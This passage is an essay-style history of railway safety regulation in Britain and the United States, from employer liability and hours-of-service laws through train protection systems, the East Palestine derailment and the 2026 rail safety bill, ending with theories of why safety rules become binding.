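Aldrich estimates that a death that had once cost a railroad perhaps $200 cost $2,000 under the 1908 law. The 4,534 employee deaths that McDonald records for 1907 would have cost the industry about $907,000 at the earlier figure and about $9.1 million at the later one. American railroads were then taking in more than $2.3 billion a year, so the cost would have risen from about 0.04 per cent of revenue to about 0.4 per cent. As a share of the roughly $790 million left after operating expenses, it would have risen from 0.1 per cent to a little over 1 per cent.

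Even the higher figure was too small to threaten the industry. It also includes deaths that fell outside the federal law, but it leaves out injuries. With 87,644 injuries recorded in 1907, every $100 in the average cost of an injury would have added about $8.8 million.

What a company saved by preventing one more death mattered more than the size of the bill. In the 1890s, opponents of the Safety Appliance Act had estimated that fitting a freight car cost $75. By that estimate, a death that cost a company $200 was equivalent to fitting fewer than three cars, while one that cost $2,000 was equivalent to fitting about 27. Many precautions that had not been worth buying would now pay for themselves, especially cheap ones such as machine guards or better training.

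### Safety departments and "Safety First"

According to Aldrich, large American companies began to set up joint committees of workers and managers, and safety departments run by engineers. They looked for hidden dangers, and in 1913 they founded the National Safety Council to share information. The railroads' "Safety First" campaign also taught employees how to avoid accidents. This made sense under the new law, because a worker's carelessness now reduced what the company owed him instead of eliminating it.

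It is harder to show that liability caused the improvement in safety. *Historical Industry and Safety Overview*, a history of federal railroad safety law, gives employee deaths and workforce size from the ICC's bulletins. Its count for 1907 is 4,218 deaths, a little lower than McDonald's. Deaths per thousand employees were 2.5 in 1907, 1.8 in 1908, 1.9 in 1909 and 2.2 in 1910. The rate was down to 1.0 by 1923 and 0.8 by 1929.

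The new law came too late to explain the sharp fall in the death rate in 1908. A financial crisis had cut traffic, and the workforce shrank by 14 per cent. The death rate rose again as business recovered, even though the law was now in force. The long decline came after 1910, when several things were changing at once. Aldrich credits higher accident costs and the new safety departments, but also notes that lower labour turnover meant fewer inexperienced workers.

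New equipment rules probably explain less of this decline. Aldrich thinks that the many safety regulations Congress passed after 1900 had little effect even together, because they dealt with minor risks. For example, McDonald reports that locomotive boiler accidents killed 86 people in 1915 and 12 in 1935. This was a large proportional improvement, but railroad work as a whole killed more than two thousand employees in 1915.

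Other industries offer some support for the liability explanation. In steel, where large companies also faced higher accident costs, the death rate fell by about two-thirds between 1910–13 and 1937–39. Safety in underground coal mining improved only modestly. Many mining companies were small, and small firms paid much the same insurance premium whatever their safety record, so preventing an accident saved them little. We would expect this difference if accident costs influenced safety, but steelworks and coal mines also differ in many other ways.

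The liability explanation fits Britain less well. British companies had paid automatic compensation since 1898, but they started their own "Safety Movement" only in 1913, after the American campaign had begun. Esbester argues that they wanted to head off legislation, and he quotes Aldrich's similar view that the American campaign shielded companies from costlier regulation. The higher cost of accidents may have made such a campaign worth paying for, but British companies seem to have acted only when threatened with a new law.

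The British campaign used articles, booklets and photographs of men working safely and unsafely, and required no expensive equipment. In their own statistics, the companies blamed employees' carelessness for more than 95 per cent of casualties, and government investigators put the figure at about 90 per cent. Few people asked why the job put men among moving trains. By then the companies and the government inspectors had become close. Arthur Yorke, the chief inspecting officer until 1913, joined the Great Western's board the following year. The 1840 Act, which barred recent directors from becoming inspectors, did not prevent such moves.

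### Why American railroads were deadlier

Aldrich's figures put the death rate for all British railway workers at 1.14 per thousand in 1889, 0.95 in 1895 and 0.89 in 1901. The American rates were 2.67, 2.31 and 2.50. This might suggest that Britain's stricter laws saved lives, but American railroads carried mainly freight, which was more dangerous work. Aldrich's rates for trainmen make it possible to estimate how much this mattered:

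| Deaths per 1,000 trainmen | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
| British | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |
| Difference | 4.26 | 3.23 | 5.14 |
| – from coupling | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| – from falls and overhead obstructions | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| – from everything else | 0.22 | 0.42 | 3.07 |

Aldrich gives no British rate for falls and overhead obstructions, so the table treats it as zero. The true rate was slightly higher, but few men can have died on the roofs of British goods wagons because they worked the brakes from the ground. With the rate set at zero, coupling and roof work explain up to 95 per cent of the difference in 1889 and up to 87 per cent in 1895, which leaves little for liability law to explain.

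By 1901 they explained at most 40 per cent. Automatic couplers had almost closed the gap in coupling deaths, but the gap in other deaths had grown by 2.65 per thousand. About two-thirds of that growth came from a rise in the American rate, while federal liability law hardly changed. Aldrich describes American lines as poorly built and short of signals, which would have made the heavy traffic of those years more dangerous. The other third came from a fall in the British rate. The compensation law may have contributed, but this rate had already fallen by about as much between 1889 and 1895, before the law existed.

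### Asleep on the engine

Even the best equipment could fail to prevent an accident if drivers or signalmen were exhausted. In 1890 a driver and fireman on the London and South Western Railway missed a signal after nearly 16½ hours on duty, and the inspector, Major Marindin, was convinced that they had been asleep, or nearly so. Another company had kept a man of nearly 60 out in freezing fog for 21½ of 24 hours to warn drivers of signals they could not see. It gave him six hours' rest and sent him out again, and two hours later a train killed him.

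The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* required reports on working hours, as Parliament had once done for signals and brakes. Companies had to tell the Board of Trade which staff responsible for train safety worked more than a set number of hours, which the Board fixed at twelve. In a January 1891 debate recorded in Hansard, the MP Francis Channing read out the results for fourteen leading companies. Of 55,278 men, 33,179 had worked more than twelve hours at a stretch in September 1889. Drivers and firemen had worked 69,825 shifts of fifteen hours or more, and 7,341 of eighteen or more.

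Channing argued that the companies were saving money by not hiring the extra men they needed. He admitted that some employees wanted the overtime pay, but passengers bore part of the risk. He wanted the Board to have the power to make companies set reasonable hours, but did not ask for a legal maximum.

A select committee then took evidence from railwaymen, who testified at some risk. The Cambrian Railways dismissed one of them, the stationmaster John Hood, mainly because of charges that arose from his testimony. The committee found similar complaints from three other witnesses unfounded. But in April 1892, Hansard records, the Commons ordered three of the company's directors, one of them an MP, and its former manager to appear before it and explain themselves.

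The Irish Statute Book's *Railway Regulation Act 1893* sets out the system that followed. Workers, or someone acting for them, could complain to the Board that their hours were excessive. If the Board agreed, it could order the company to submit a reasonable timetable of duty. If the company refused, or broke the timetable, the Board could take it to the Railway and Canal Commission, and a company that defied the Commission faced a fine of up to £100 a day. A union could complain on its members' behalf, so an individual did not have to take the risk that Hood had taken.

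The Act set no maximum hours, so a company that nobody complained about had no specific duty. Enforcement was slow but had some effect. In August 1894, according to Hansard, one company agreed to cut shifts from twelve hours to ten in signal boxes along one section of its line. On the same day a minister admitted that the Great Eastern had made no further cuts on its line to Ipswich, and that the Board was still considering whether to prosecute. David Lloyd George, then President of the Board, said in Hansard (1906) that the Act had been of great value in reducing hours. Later that year another minister agreed that hours had fallen but said there was room for improvement.

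The government was mainly concerned for passengers. In 1907 it refused to extend the Act to railway clerks, some of whom worked sixteen hours a day, because the power under the Act rested "mainly" on public safety (Hansard, 1907). *Working 9-5?*, a history of railwaymen's hours, reports that long days remained common in manual jobs until the First World War.

Congress set a fixed limit on railroad working hours in the Hours of Service Act of March 1907. President Theodore Roosevelt had asked for such a limit three years in a row, while the railroads argued that it would be expensive and would disrupt the harvest traffic. According to McDonald, the Act barred train crews from working more than sixteen hours in a row, or more than sixteen in any twenty-four, and required ten hours off after sixteen consecutive hours. Telegraph operators and dispatchers could work up to nine hours in offices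 that never closed and up to thirteen in those open only by day. The Act made exceptions for emergencies.

This rule was easier to enforce than the British one, because an official could check it by comparing two times on a record, without deciding what was reasonable. But it was also less strict. An American crew could lawfully work four hours beyond the point at which British companies had to report a shift, and almost as long as the two men Marindin believed had fallen asleep.

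### Rules for British goods yards

In 1899 accidents killed 582 British railway employees and injured 15,584. The *Railway Employment (Prevention of Accidents) Act 1900* let the Board of Trade make rules on twelve listed dangers, including poor lighting in yards and badly placed brake levers. The Board could also make rules on other avoidable dangers if a company failed to deal with them. Companies could object, and if the Board did not satisfy them, the Railway and Canal Commission decided whether the objection was reasonable. The Board and the Commission both had to consider whether a rule would materially interfere with trade.

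Rules that cost the companies little came into force quickly. Hansard (1903) lists nine that had applied since August 1902, on matters such as labelling wagons and protecting men who repaired the track. After complaints about lighting, inspectors visited 46 stations and yards, and the companies had made or were making every improvement the inspectors thought essential.

Brake levers on both sides of wagons, which saved men from having to cross to reach them, were much more expensive. The companies took the draft rule to the Commission, and the Board had to rewrite it. Esbester reports that the final version came only in 1911 and gave the largest wagon owners up to twenty years to comply. The companies kept getting extensions until the government suspended the rules in 1939. A committee of officials, companies and unions, set up in 1906, decided after six meetings that fitting automatic couplers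 to existing wagons was impracticable. Collieries owned many of the wagons and opposed the expense, much as private owners had in 1889.

### Counting the injured

American officials needed reliable figures to tell whether any of these laws worked. A federal Act of March 1901 made interstate railroads report their accidents to the ICC, but it was too vague and gave the Commission little authority. The Accident Reports Act of May 1910 replaced it. McDonald explains that companies now had to report under oath every collision, derailment or other accident that caused injury or damaged equipment or track, and state its cause. Failure to report carried a fine of up to $100. The ICC could investigate serious accidents, summon witnesses and demand documents. Railroads generally disliked reporting but preferred one national system to a different one in each state.

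Recorded employee injuries then rose 68 per cent in two years, from 75,006 in 1909 to 95,671 in 1910 and 126,039 in 1911. Work was probably becoming more dangerous as traffic recovered, but deaths rose much less, by 38 per cent in McDonald's figures (from 2,610 to 3,602) and by 17 per cent in the ICC bulletins (from 2,843 to 3,322).

If actual injuries rose as fast as deaths, better reporting accounts for about 44 per cent of the extra injuries based on the first series, and about 75 per cent based on the second. The higher estimate seems more likely because passenger injuries, which McDonald thinks companies had always recorded fairly accurately, rose by 17 per cent over the same two years, as did deaths in the ICC bulletins. The comparison is imperfect, since passengers and freight crews faced different dangers.

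The new law was probably not the only reason for the fuller records. Companies reported 19 employee injuries for every death in 1907 and 29 in 1909, before the Act applied. The ratio reached 46 in 1913 and 64 in 1915. Workers who could now win damages had more reason to report injuries, and the new safety departments had more reason to count them. In Britain, recorded injuries had also risen when the Board of Trade broadened the definition of a reportable accident in 1895 and again in 1906. Between 1907 and 1916, reported injuries to American railroad employees rose by 83 per cent while employee deaths fell by 41 per cent, so the injury count alone does not show that the work became more dangerous.

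## 1906–2026: automatic train control and independent accident investigators

The block system, interlocking and air brakes still relied on the driver to see a signal and obey it. Train protection is equipment that stops or slows the train when the driver fails to. Engineers had early forms of it before the First World War, but Britain finished fitting it to its main lines only in 2003 and the United States in 2020.

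### The American orders of the 1920s

Starting in 1903, the ICC asked Congress for a law requiring block signals. In 1906 Congress instead told the ICC to study them, along with devices for controlling trains automatically. McDonald reports that the ICC recommended compulsory block signals in February 1907 but admitted that it lacked operating data and that the signals' advantages were still theoretical. By then, British law had required companies to use block signals for well over a decade.

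Congress paid for more research. A Block Signal and Train Control Board tested equipment for five years, with help from railroad officials and suppliers. In June 1912 it recommended making block signals compulsory under certain conditions, but thought automatic train stops needed more development. In 1920 the ICC got the power to order train stops. In January 1922 it asked more than fifty companies to explain why they should not have to install them on busy lines, and that June it ordered 49 of them to do so. It added another 47 in January 1924.

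The first order came sixteen years after the first study, and the orders covered only selected lines. McDonald gives 1954 as the peak year, with just over 17,000 miles of "signaled track". He presumably means track with train control, because ordinary block signals covered far more track.

The companies could argue that train control would save few lives. According to ICC figures in *Historical Industry and Safety Overview*, passenger deaths fell from 571 in 1907 to 102 in 1923, before most of the ordered equipment was due. They fell further, to 30 in 1931, but fewer people were travelling by then. Most of the decline therefore came from causes other than train control.

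In 1937 Congress let the ICC require signals and train control on any line. Companies could no longer remove existing equipment, and they had to submit their signalling rules for approval. McDonald writes that most companies didn't submit any, so the ICC wrote the rules itself in 1939.

The best-known rule followed a collision at Naperville, Illinois, in April 1946, when one express ran into the back of another and 45 people died. From June 1947 the ICC required block signals wherever passenger trains could exceed 59 miles an hour or freight trains 49. Where any train could exceed 79, the company also needed automatic train control, an automatic stop or signals inside the cab. The rule was easy to enforce because an official only had to compare a line's speed limit with its equipment. But a company could avoid the last requirement by limiting its trains to 79 miles an hour, and many did.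 The rule made fast trains safer but didn't require the extra equipment for slower ones, which could still kill many people if they ran past a signal.

### The Great Western's system and Harrow

In Britain, the Great Western Railway began testing a warning device in 1906. It put a metal ramp between the rails at each distant signal, which tells a driver whether to expect a stop signal ahead. When a shoe under the engine slid over the ramp, an electric current rang a bell in the cab if the signal was clear. If the signal was at caution, the ramp carried no current and a siren sounded. Later versions also applied the brakes unless the driver acknowledged the siren. A power failure could cause a false warning but never a false all-clear, just as a broken pipe caused an automatic brake to come on.

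By the late 1930s the company had fitted the device on all its main lines. No other British company used such a system on a large scale. An official committee under the chief inspecting officer studied train control in the 1920s, but the government could not order companies to install it because the 1889 Act covered only the block system, interlocking and brakes. Some companies thought brighter electric signals were a better use of their money.

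On 8 October 1952 an express from Perth passed a caution signal and two stop signals at Harrow and Wealdstone, north-west of London, and hit a local train standing in the station. An express coming the other way then ran into the wreckage. The two collisions killed 112 people. The caution signal was a bright electric one, so better signals alone had not been enough. The inspecting officer concluded that a warning system like the Great Western's would have prevented the accident.

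The network had been publicly owned since 1948, and British Railways, which ran it, was already testing a magnetic version of the device. After Harrow it began installing this Automatic Warning System on its main lines, but progress was slow. In December 1957 a driver missed caution signals in fog near Lewisham, on a line that did not yet have the system, and 90 people died.

Even where the warning system was installed, the brakes stayed off once a driver pressed a button to acknowledge the warning, and nothing stopped the train if it then ran past a red signal. On busy lines a driver might acknowledge dozens of warnings in a shift, and pressing the button could become a habit.

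### Putting a price on train protection

On 12 December 1988 a crowded train ran into the back of another near Clapham Junction in London, and 35 people died. A technician rewiring a signal had left an old wire in place, which stopped the signal from turning red. He had worked all but one day of the previous thirteen weeks. Drivers had obeyed the signal they saw, so train protection could not have prevented this accident. But Anthony Hidden, the lawyer who led the public inquiry, also looked at the wider risk of collision. In 1989 he recommended that British Rail, as British Railways was now called, install full automatic train protection within five years of choosing a design.

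Under full protection, a computer on the train has the speed limit and the distance to the next red signal. It keeps calculating the highest speed from which the train could still stop in time, and brakes if the driver exceeds it. British Rail tried two versions, on the Great Western main line and the Chiltern line out of London. In 1994 it estimated that fitting the whole network would cost several times what the railway normally thought worth spending per death prevented, and the government accepted this the following year.

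The calculation divides the cost of a system by the number of deaths it should prevent. To use invented figures, if full protection cost £600 million and prevented two deaths a year for 25 years, it would cost £12 million for each of the 50 deaths prevented. The government at the time valued preventing a road death at less than £1 million. On these figures, the same money would save many more people if spent on roads.

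If a simpler system cost £200 million and prevented 70 per cent of those deaths, or 35, it would cost about £5.7 million per death prevented. Replacing it with full protection would then cost another £400 million and prevent only 15 more deaths, at nearly £27 million each. Installing the cheaper system first therefore makes full protection much harder to justify.

The cost per death prevented depends heavily on how many deaths one expects. From 1989 to 1999, at least seven British collisions after missed signals killed 55 people, or five a year. If full protection had prevented five deaths a year in the example, the cost per death prevented would fall from £12 million to £4.8 million. But more than half of the 55 died in one collision in 1999, so an estimate of yearly deaths made in 1994 could reasonably have been much lower.

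This method has an advantage, because money spent on a railway is not available for hospitals or safer roads. It is weakest with rare disasters, since a single one can double the average. It also leaves out what the public loses when people stop trusting trains.

### The 1999 regulations and Ladbroke Grove

The simpler system that British engineers developed was the Train Protection and Warning System. At a red signal, a transmitter between the rails triggers the brakes of any train that passes. A pair of transmitters before the signal catches trains approaching too fast to stop. The first starts a timer on the train, and the train brakes if it reaches the other within about a second. If the two are 15 metres apart, for example, the system stops any train going faster than about 34 miles an hour. It is less effective against very fast trains, and the railway fitted it mainly where a missed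 signal could lead to a collision.

The Railway Safety Regulations 1999 made train protection compulsory and set a deadline of 1 January 2004 for fitting the equipment. They took effect on 30 January 2000, after the Ladbroke Grove crash, but the crash did not cause them. Ministers had made the regulations in August 1999, about two months before it.

An earlier crash may have helped. In September 1997 an express passed a red signal at Southall in west London and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The express carried one of British Rail's trial protection systems, but it was switched off, and the train's ordinary warning system was not working. The operator, Great Western Trains, was fined £1.5 million for safety offences, but a manslaughter case against it failed because prosecutors could not show that any one senior person was guilty. More than a century after a minister suggested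 that a jury might some day convict a railway's managers, the law still made such a conviction very difficult.

On 5 October 1999 a Thames Trains driver who had qualified about two weeks earlier passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, outside Paddington station. His train hit an express head-on, and 31 people died. The signal was hard to see among the overhead equipment, and drivers had passed it at red eight times in the previous six years. The train had the old warning system but no train protection system, which Thames Trains had considered and rejected after its own cost-benefit study.

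The railway finished fitting the new system by the end of 2003. Between 2004 and 2023, no passenger in Britain died in a collision caused by a missed signal. Better driver training and changes to badly placed signals probably contributed, but after a decade with seven fatal collisions, this record is strong evidence that the cheaper system removed most of the danger. In 2001, a joint public inquiry had recommended fitting a full European protection system on the fastest lines, despite its cost, but the government did not make this compulsory.

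A legal duty with a fixed date seems to have mattered more than ownership in getting safety equipment installed quickly, and the history offers little evidence that public ownership sped it up. The fastest voluntary adopter was a private company, the Great Western, but the other private companies did little for forty years. British Rail, the public owner, did more than they had, but it still hadn't equipped the Lewisham line five years after Harrow, and it decided against full protection when it had to find the money. The quickest installation came after privatisation, when the companies had a legal duty and a fixed date. That comparison is not entirely fair to British Rail, because the companies were fitting a cheap device that worked alongside the existing warning system.

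### Investigators separate from regulators

Since 1840 the same British officials had approved new railways and investigated accidents on them, and later they could also prosecute the companies. Combining these roles required fewer experts, but it meant an inspector might have to decide whether a colleague had missed a danger, as happened with the Tay Bridge. Witnesses also had reason to be careful about what they told someone who might prosecute them.

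Lord Cullen, who led the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, found that the inspectorate had not pursued the risks around Paddington vigorously enough, and he recommended a separate investigator. Parliament created the Rail Accident Investigation Branch in 2003, and it started work in October 2005. It can demand evidence, but it does not assign blame or prosecute. Most of its recommendations go to the railway regulator, which has to consider them and report what was done.

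The United States separated the two jobs much earlier, in 1967. Until then, the ICC had investigated serious accidents under the 1910 Accident Reports Act while also enforcing the safety laws. Enforcement then passed to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), and a new National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) became the main independent investigator. The NTSB publishes the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but cannot order them. The Secretary of Transportation must reply to its recommendations within 90 days but may refuse them. Courts cannot use NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so the findings do not directly increase the damages a company pays.

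The FRA soon had far more power than the ICC ever had. Before 1970, McDonald explains, an inspector who found a danger that no specific law covered could only point it out to the company. The Federal Railroad Safety Act of 1970 allowed rules on every area of railroad safety. By 1988, according to the FRA's *Milestones in Railroad Safety*, the maximum fine for most violations was $20,000 a day, compared with $100 per violation in 1893. So from 1970 the United States had an independent body that could recommend train protection and a regulator that could require it.

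### Positive train control

The NTSB began asking for train protection after two Penn Central trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, in August 1969, killing four people. Americans later called the equipment positive train control. The NTSB included it in its first list of most wanted safety improvements in 1990, but the FRA did not require it. In 1994 the FRA told Congress that the safety benefits alone would not cover the cost, and British Rail reached the same conclusion that year.

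On 12 September 2008 a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a Union Pacific freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The commuter train's engineer had been sending text messages, the last of them 22 seconds before the crash. President George W. Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act on 16 October, 34 days after the crash. Both houses had passed versions of a rail safety bill before Chatsworth, so the crash sped up legislation that was already in progress. But the crash probably also made it much harder to leave out or weaken the duty to install train control.

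A 1997 law reduced the pressure that the families' claims put on the companies by capping total damages from a passenger rail accident at $200 million. Metrolink and the contractor that employed the engineer paid the full amount, and the judge who divided it said it was not enough.

The Act required positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most poisonous chemicals. The system had to prevent trains from colliding, derailing because of speeding, entering track where people were working, or running through switches left in the wrong position. An onboard computer uses satellite positioning and radio to track the train's location and what lies ahead, and it applies the brakes if the engineer does not.

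Any company's engine also had to work with the equipment on any other company's line. As with the automatic coupler, equipment that worked only on its owner's trains would have left much of the danger in place. AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines* reports that the requirement applied to 41 railroads, including the seven largest freight companies, Amtrak and 28 commuter railroads.

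By the autumn of 2015 most railroads were far from ready for the year-end deadline. They had needed to develop software that did not exist in 2008 and find radio frequencies for it. In 2013 federal officials stopped them from putting up thousands of antenna poles until the government had reviewed the effects on historic and tribal sites. Commuter railroads, which depend on public money, had trouble paying. The freight companies then warned that they would stop carrying passengers and dangerous chemicals over unequipped lines from 1 January 2016, when doing so would become illegal. In October Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018.

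A company could get until the end of 2020 if it met certain conditions. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, these included having installed its hardware and secured its radio frequencies, providing a schedule for finishing as soon as practicable, and promising in writing to comply fully by the deadline in that schedule. When the department reported on these schedules, only four railroads had said they were fully finished.

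The threat to stop trains shows a limit to heavy penalties. A regulator can easily punish one company that falls behind, because the others can keep running. When nearly every company is late, enforcing the law could stop traffic that the whole country needs, and the companies know it. The conditions attached to the second deadline partly addressed this problem by letting officials check intermediate steps and deal with late companies one at a time.

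People died because positive train control was delayed. In December 2017 an Amtrak train on its first run over a new route entered a 30-mile-an-hour curve near DuPont, Washington, at 78 miles an hour and derailed, killing three people. The system was not yet working there, almost two years after the original deadline.

On 29 December 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the technology was working on all 57,536 required route miles, about two-fifths of the freight network. Mass Transit's *FRA* notes that this was two days before the deadline. The work had taken just over twelve years, though Congress had first allowed seven.

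The companies and commuter railroads together spent roughly $15 billion on the system. The NTSB counted more than 150 accidents over about fifty years that it could have prevented. Those accidents killed more than 300 people, or about six a year. If the system prevents six deaths a year for thirty years, it will have cost about $83 million per death prevented. This figure leaves out maintenance, which would raise it, and the injuries, damage and chemical spills avoided, which would lower it. The FRA's own 2010 analysis included these factors and still found about $20 of cost for every dollar of benefit.

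By this measure Britain made the better choice. It got most of the benefit from a cheaper device within about four years of making it compulsory. Positive train control does protect against more kinds of accident, including trains taking curves too fast, and some American lines had no warning system to build on. But the American regulator could have required something simpler decades earlier. Instead it weighed only the expensive system against its cost and then did nothing, so Congress chose that system in the weeks after a disaster.

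### East Palestine

Positive train control cannot detect a failing wheel. On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio. Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing* summarises the NTSB's findings that a wheel bearing had overheated and failed, and that 38 cars left the track, eleven of them carrying hazardous materials. Nobody died in the derailment. Days later, officials agreed to release and burn the chemicals in five tank cars, which sent a black cloud over the town. The NTSB later found that the burn had been unnecessary.

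Three trackside detectors had measured the bearing's temperature. It was 38°F above the surrounding air at the first, 103°F above at the second, about ten miles on, and 253°F above at the third, another twenty miles on. The company's rules told crews to stop and inspect a bearing at 170°F above air temperature, but the third detector raised the alarm too late. If the temperature rose steadily, a detector halfway between the last two would have read about 178°F, and the crew would have stopped nearly ten miles earlier. Bearings do not always heat steadily, so this is only a rough estimate. No federal rule required such detectors or set their spacing or alarm temperatures.

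Norfolk Southern agreed to pay $600 million to settle residents' claims, about 5 per cent of its 2023 revenue. The large freight companies promised to install about a thousand more detectors. Ohio's two senators, one a Democrat and the other the Republican JD Vance, introduced a Railway Safety Act within a month of the derailment, but that Congress ended without passing it.

The bill came back in 2026 as an amendment to a $580 billion transport bill. Yurk, in *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee*, reports that President Donald Trump supported it and that the House transportation committee adopted it in May by 54 votes to 11, against the wishes of its Republican chairman, Sam Graves. *Amendment Offered by Mr. Nehls of Texas* (Nehls, 2026) has sections on trains carrying hazardous materials, very long trains, inspections, and equipment for detecting defects. The amendment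 would also require two-person crews on freight trains.

Supporters of the bill argue that the companies will not do enough unless the law makes them. *Bipartisan rail safety bill must not be ignored* (2026), an editorial in the News and Sentinel, a West Virginia newspaper, complains that politicians have accepted worthless assurances from the industry since 2023. The case for the detector section is the strongest because it deals with what went wrong at East Palestine, an inspector can check whether a detector is there and working, and a company that already has enough detectors would have little to pay.

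The crew requirement is harder to defend as a response to East Palestine. Free State Foundation's *Why Is Vance Supporting Overregulation of Rail Service?* (2026) notes that the train had a crew of three, none of whom could have prevented the derailment. A second crew member may still be useful in an emergency, and passengers and people living near the tracks might reasonably want one on board. But railroad unions also have an interest in protecting jobs, and the companies have an interest in spending less on wages.

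The companies mainly argue that safety is already improving without new mandates. The Association of American Railroads (2026) complains that the bill goes well beyond the causes of accidents like East Palestine and would raise costs throughout the freight network. In Eno Center for Transportation's *Innovation in Rail*, the association's president, Ian Jefferies, says, citing the FRA, that 2025 was the safest year on record by several measures, including derailment rate and employee injuries. He also argues that old rules often stop companies from using automated inspection to meet their legal duties. The Free State Foundation puts railroad accidents at 8,205 in 1980 and 1,818 in 2023, a fall of 78 per cent.

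These figures are good evidence that American railroads have become much safer, but weaker evidence that regulation is unnecessary, because the railroads were under federal safety rules throughout the period and had to install positive train control during it. A minor yard derailment also counts the same in accident totals as one that burns vinyl chloride beside a town. But Jefferies has a fair point about rules that prescribe a method of inspection. On the same day, the House committee narrowly adopted a separate amendment on human track inspections, which could keep inspectors doing by eye what a machine may do better.

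The transport bill then stalled. In July Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked senators to attach the rail safety measure even to a temporary extension of existing law. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican chair of one of the main Senate committees involved, was leaning against it, according to *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described strong opposition in both chambers. In September Congress extended the existing transport law to 11 December without settling the dispute.

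The Democrats' victories in the November elections improved the bill's chances. *Rail safety legislation within reach for Senate Democrats* (Datoc and Sivak, 2026) reported on 21 November that Senator Maria Cantwell, who was preparing to lead the Senate Commerce Committee again, called the bill "absolutely" a priority. It still had not become law almost four years after the East Palestine derailment.

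## Rival explanations of why the rules became binding

Historians and economists have proposed several explanations of why safety rules pass and stick, and the railway record supports some much better than others. The outcry over the East Palestine derailment has not yet produced a law. In 1908, Congress passed a law on carrying explosives because the railroads wanted it, even though the press and the unions had shown little interest.

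### Officials who learned on the job

MacDonagh, who had studied the laws protecting emigrants on passenger ships, argued in *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government* (1958) that British regulation grew largely through its own momentum. In his account, the public learns of an evil it finds intolerable, and Parliament passes a first law that achieves little. The government then appoints officers to enforce it. They find out why it fails and press for more power, and a later law gives them some. Bartrip (1982), in *British Government Inspection, 1832–1875*, notes that even MacDonagh's critic Henry Parris agreed that inspectors helped develop their own powers.

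In *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government* (1960), Parris complained that MacDonagh ignored how ideas could influence officials without their noticing. Gowan, in *The Origins of the Administrative Elite*, describes a fiercer attack by the historian Jenifer Hart, who credited much of the change to deliberate planning by followers of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham.

If MacDonagh was right, railway laws would contain what inspectors had recommended, and they do. The 1889 Act took its brake conditions almost word for word from the Board of Trade's circular. Inspectors would also have wanted more power as they gained experience, but many did not. Yolland and Tyler both knew the history of Walton Junction but drew opposite conclusions from it. As late as 1899, according to Esbester, the inspector Francis Marindin told a royal commission that extra powers would take responsibility away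 from the companies, where it belonged. In 1894, according to Hansard's *Overwork on Railways*, an MP asked for sub-inspectors recruited from railway workers, and the minister replied that he had enough staff.

This evidence favours Parris on the role of ideas. Officials learned from experience which devices worked, but their decision to ask for the power to require those devices depended on their beliefs about responsibility.

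### Disasters and the press

If disasters forced legislators to act, laws should follow soon after deadly accidents and address their causes. Armagh fits this well, as do the American signalling rule after Naperville and the positive train control law after Chatsworth. Shipton and East Palestine don't fit, and neither do the 1893 coupler law, which followed no particular disaster, and the British train protection regulations, which ministers made two months before Ladbroke Grove.

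In the cases that fit this explanation, someone had already prepared the remedy before the disaster. The Board had been recommending the 1889 measures for years, and both houses of Congress had passed rail safety bills before Chatsworth. A disaster seems to speed up an existing bill but rarely to produce a new one.

Public anger can also build slowly. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, quote a legal historian's judgment that victims' rage counted for very little in 1840 but was "a roaring force" by 1890. By then far more Americans worked for large companies or depended on them. National magazines could also attack big business without local firms' support. This gradual change fits the coupler law better than any single accident does, although the best-known magazine campaigns came after 1900, too late to have helped it pass.

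### Companies that wanted a law

In 1965 the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the railroads had been "the most important single advocates of federal regulation" between 1877 and 1916. According to Harbeson (1967), in *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916*, Kolko reasoned that the companies wanted the federal government to stabilize their rates and profits because they could not do so through their own agreements. They also preferred federal regulation to state laws, which they found punitive and harder to influence. Kolko accepted that the railroads had not started the movement for regulation and that they needed the support of some of their customers.

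Kolko's argument was mostly about rates, and other historians dispute it even on that subject. The older view was that farmers and other shippers demanded regulation and the railroads bitterly resisted it. Maggor (2024), in *Escaping the Periphery*, argues that rate regulation imposed political priorities and costs on the railroads to build up manufacturing in the West.

If the argument holds for safety, companies should support a federal rule where state rules conflict. This fits the 1910 accident reporting law, since the railroads disliked reporting but preferred one national system to many. But they opposed the limits on working hours, which the argument doesn't explain. It also can't explain the British laws, because Parliament legislated for the whole country and there were no state laws to escape.

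*Regulating Transportation of Hazardous Substances* (Aldrich, 2002) describes the best example of railroads seeking a safety law. The Pennsylvania Railroad, which had more explosives makers along its lines than any other railroad, wrote some of the first rules for carrying explosives. It found the rules difficult to enforce, and competition made it hard to be stricter than other railroads. One of its executives, James McCrea, helped prepare a bill that went before Congress in 1904.

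In May 1905 a train hit a load of dynamite at Harrisburg, on the Pennsylvania Railroad's own line, killing about 20 people and injuring about 100. The railroads' national association then drew up voluntary rules and created a Bureau of Explosives to inspect shipments. McCrea kept lobbying, sending identical letters to three senators in March 1908, and federal regulation began that year.

There was little outside pressure for any of this. Aldrich found no interest in the subject in popular magazines, probably because explosives killed or injured so few people. They caused 132 of the more than 120,000 railroad deaths and injuries in 1907.

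The railroads had reasons to want the law. If a manufacturer packed dynamite badly, the railroad's train could blow up. A federal rule bound rival railroads as well as the manufacturers, who would bear most of the burden. The railroads also kept much of the control. Their bureau went on writing the rules, the ICC gave them legal force, and Congress formally approved the arrangement in 1921.

In 2026 the railroads' association opposed a bill that would have made its own members pay for new rules on trains carrying hazardous materials. The companies' interest in regulation therefore seems to have depended on who would have to change, as it had with couplers.

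### Devices that paid for themselves

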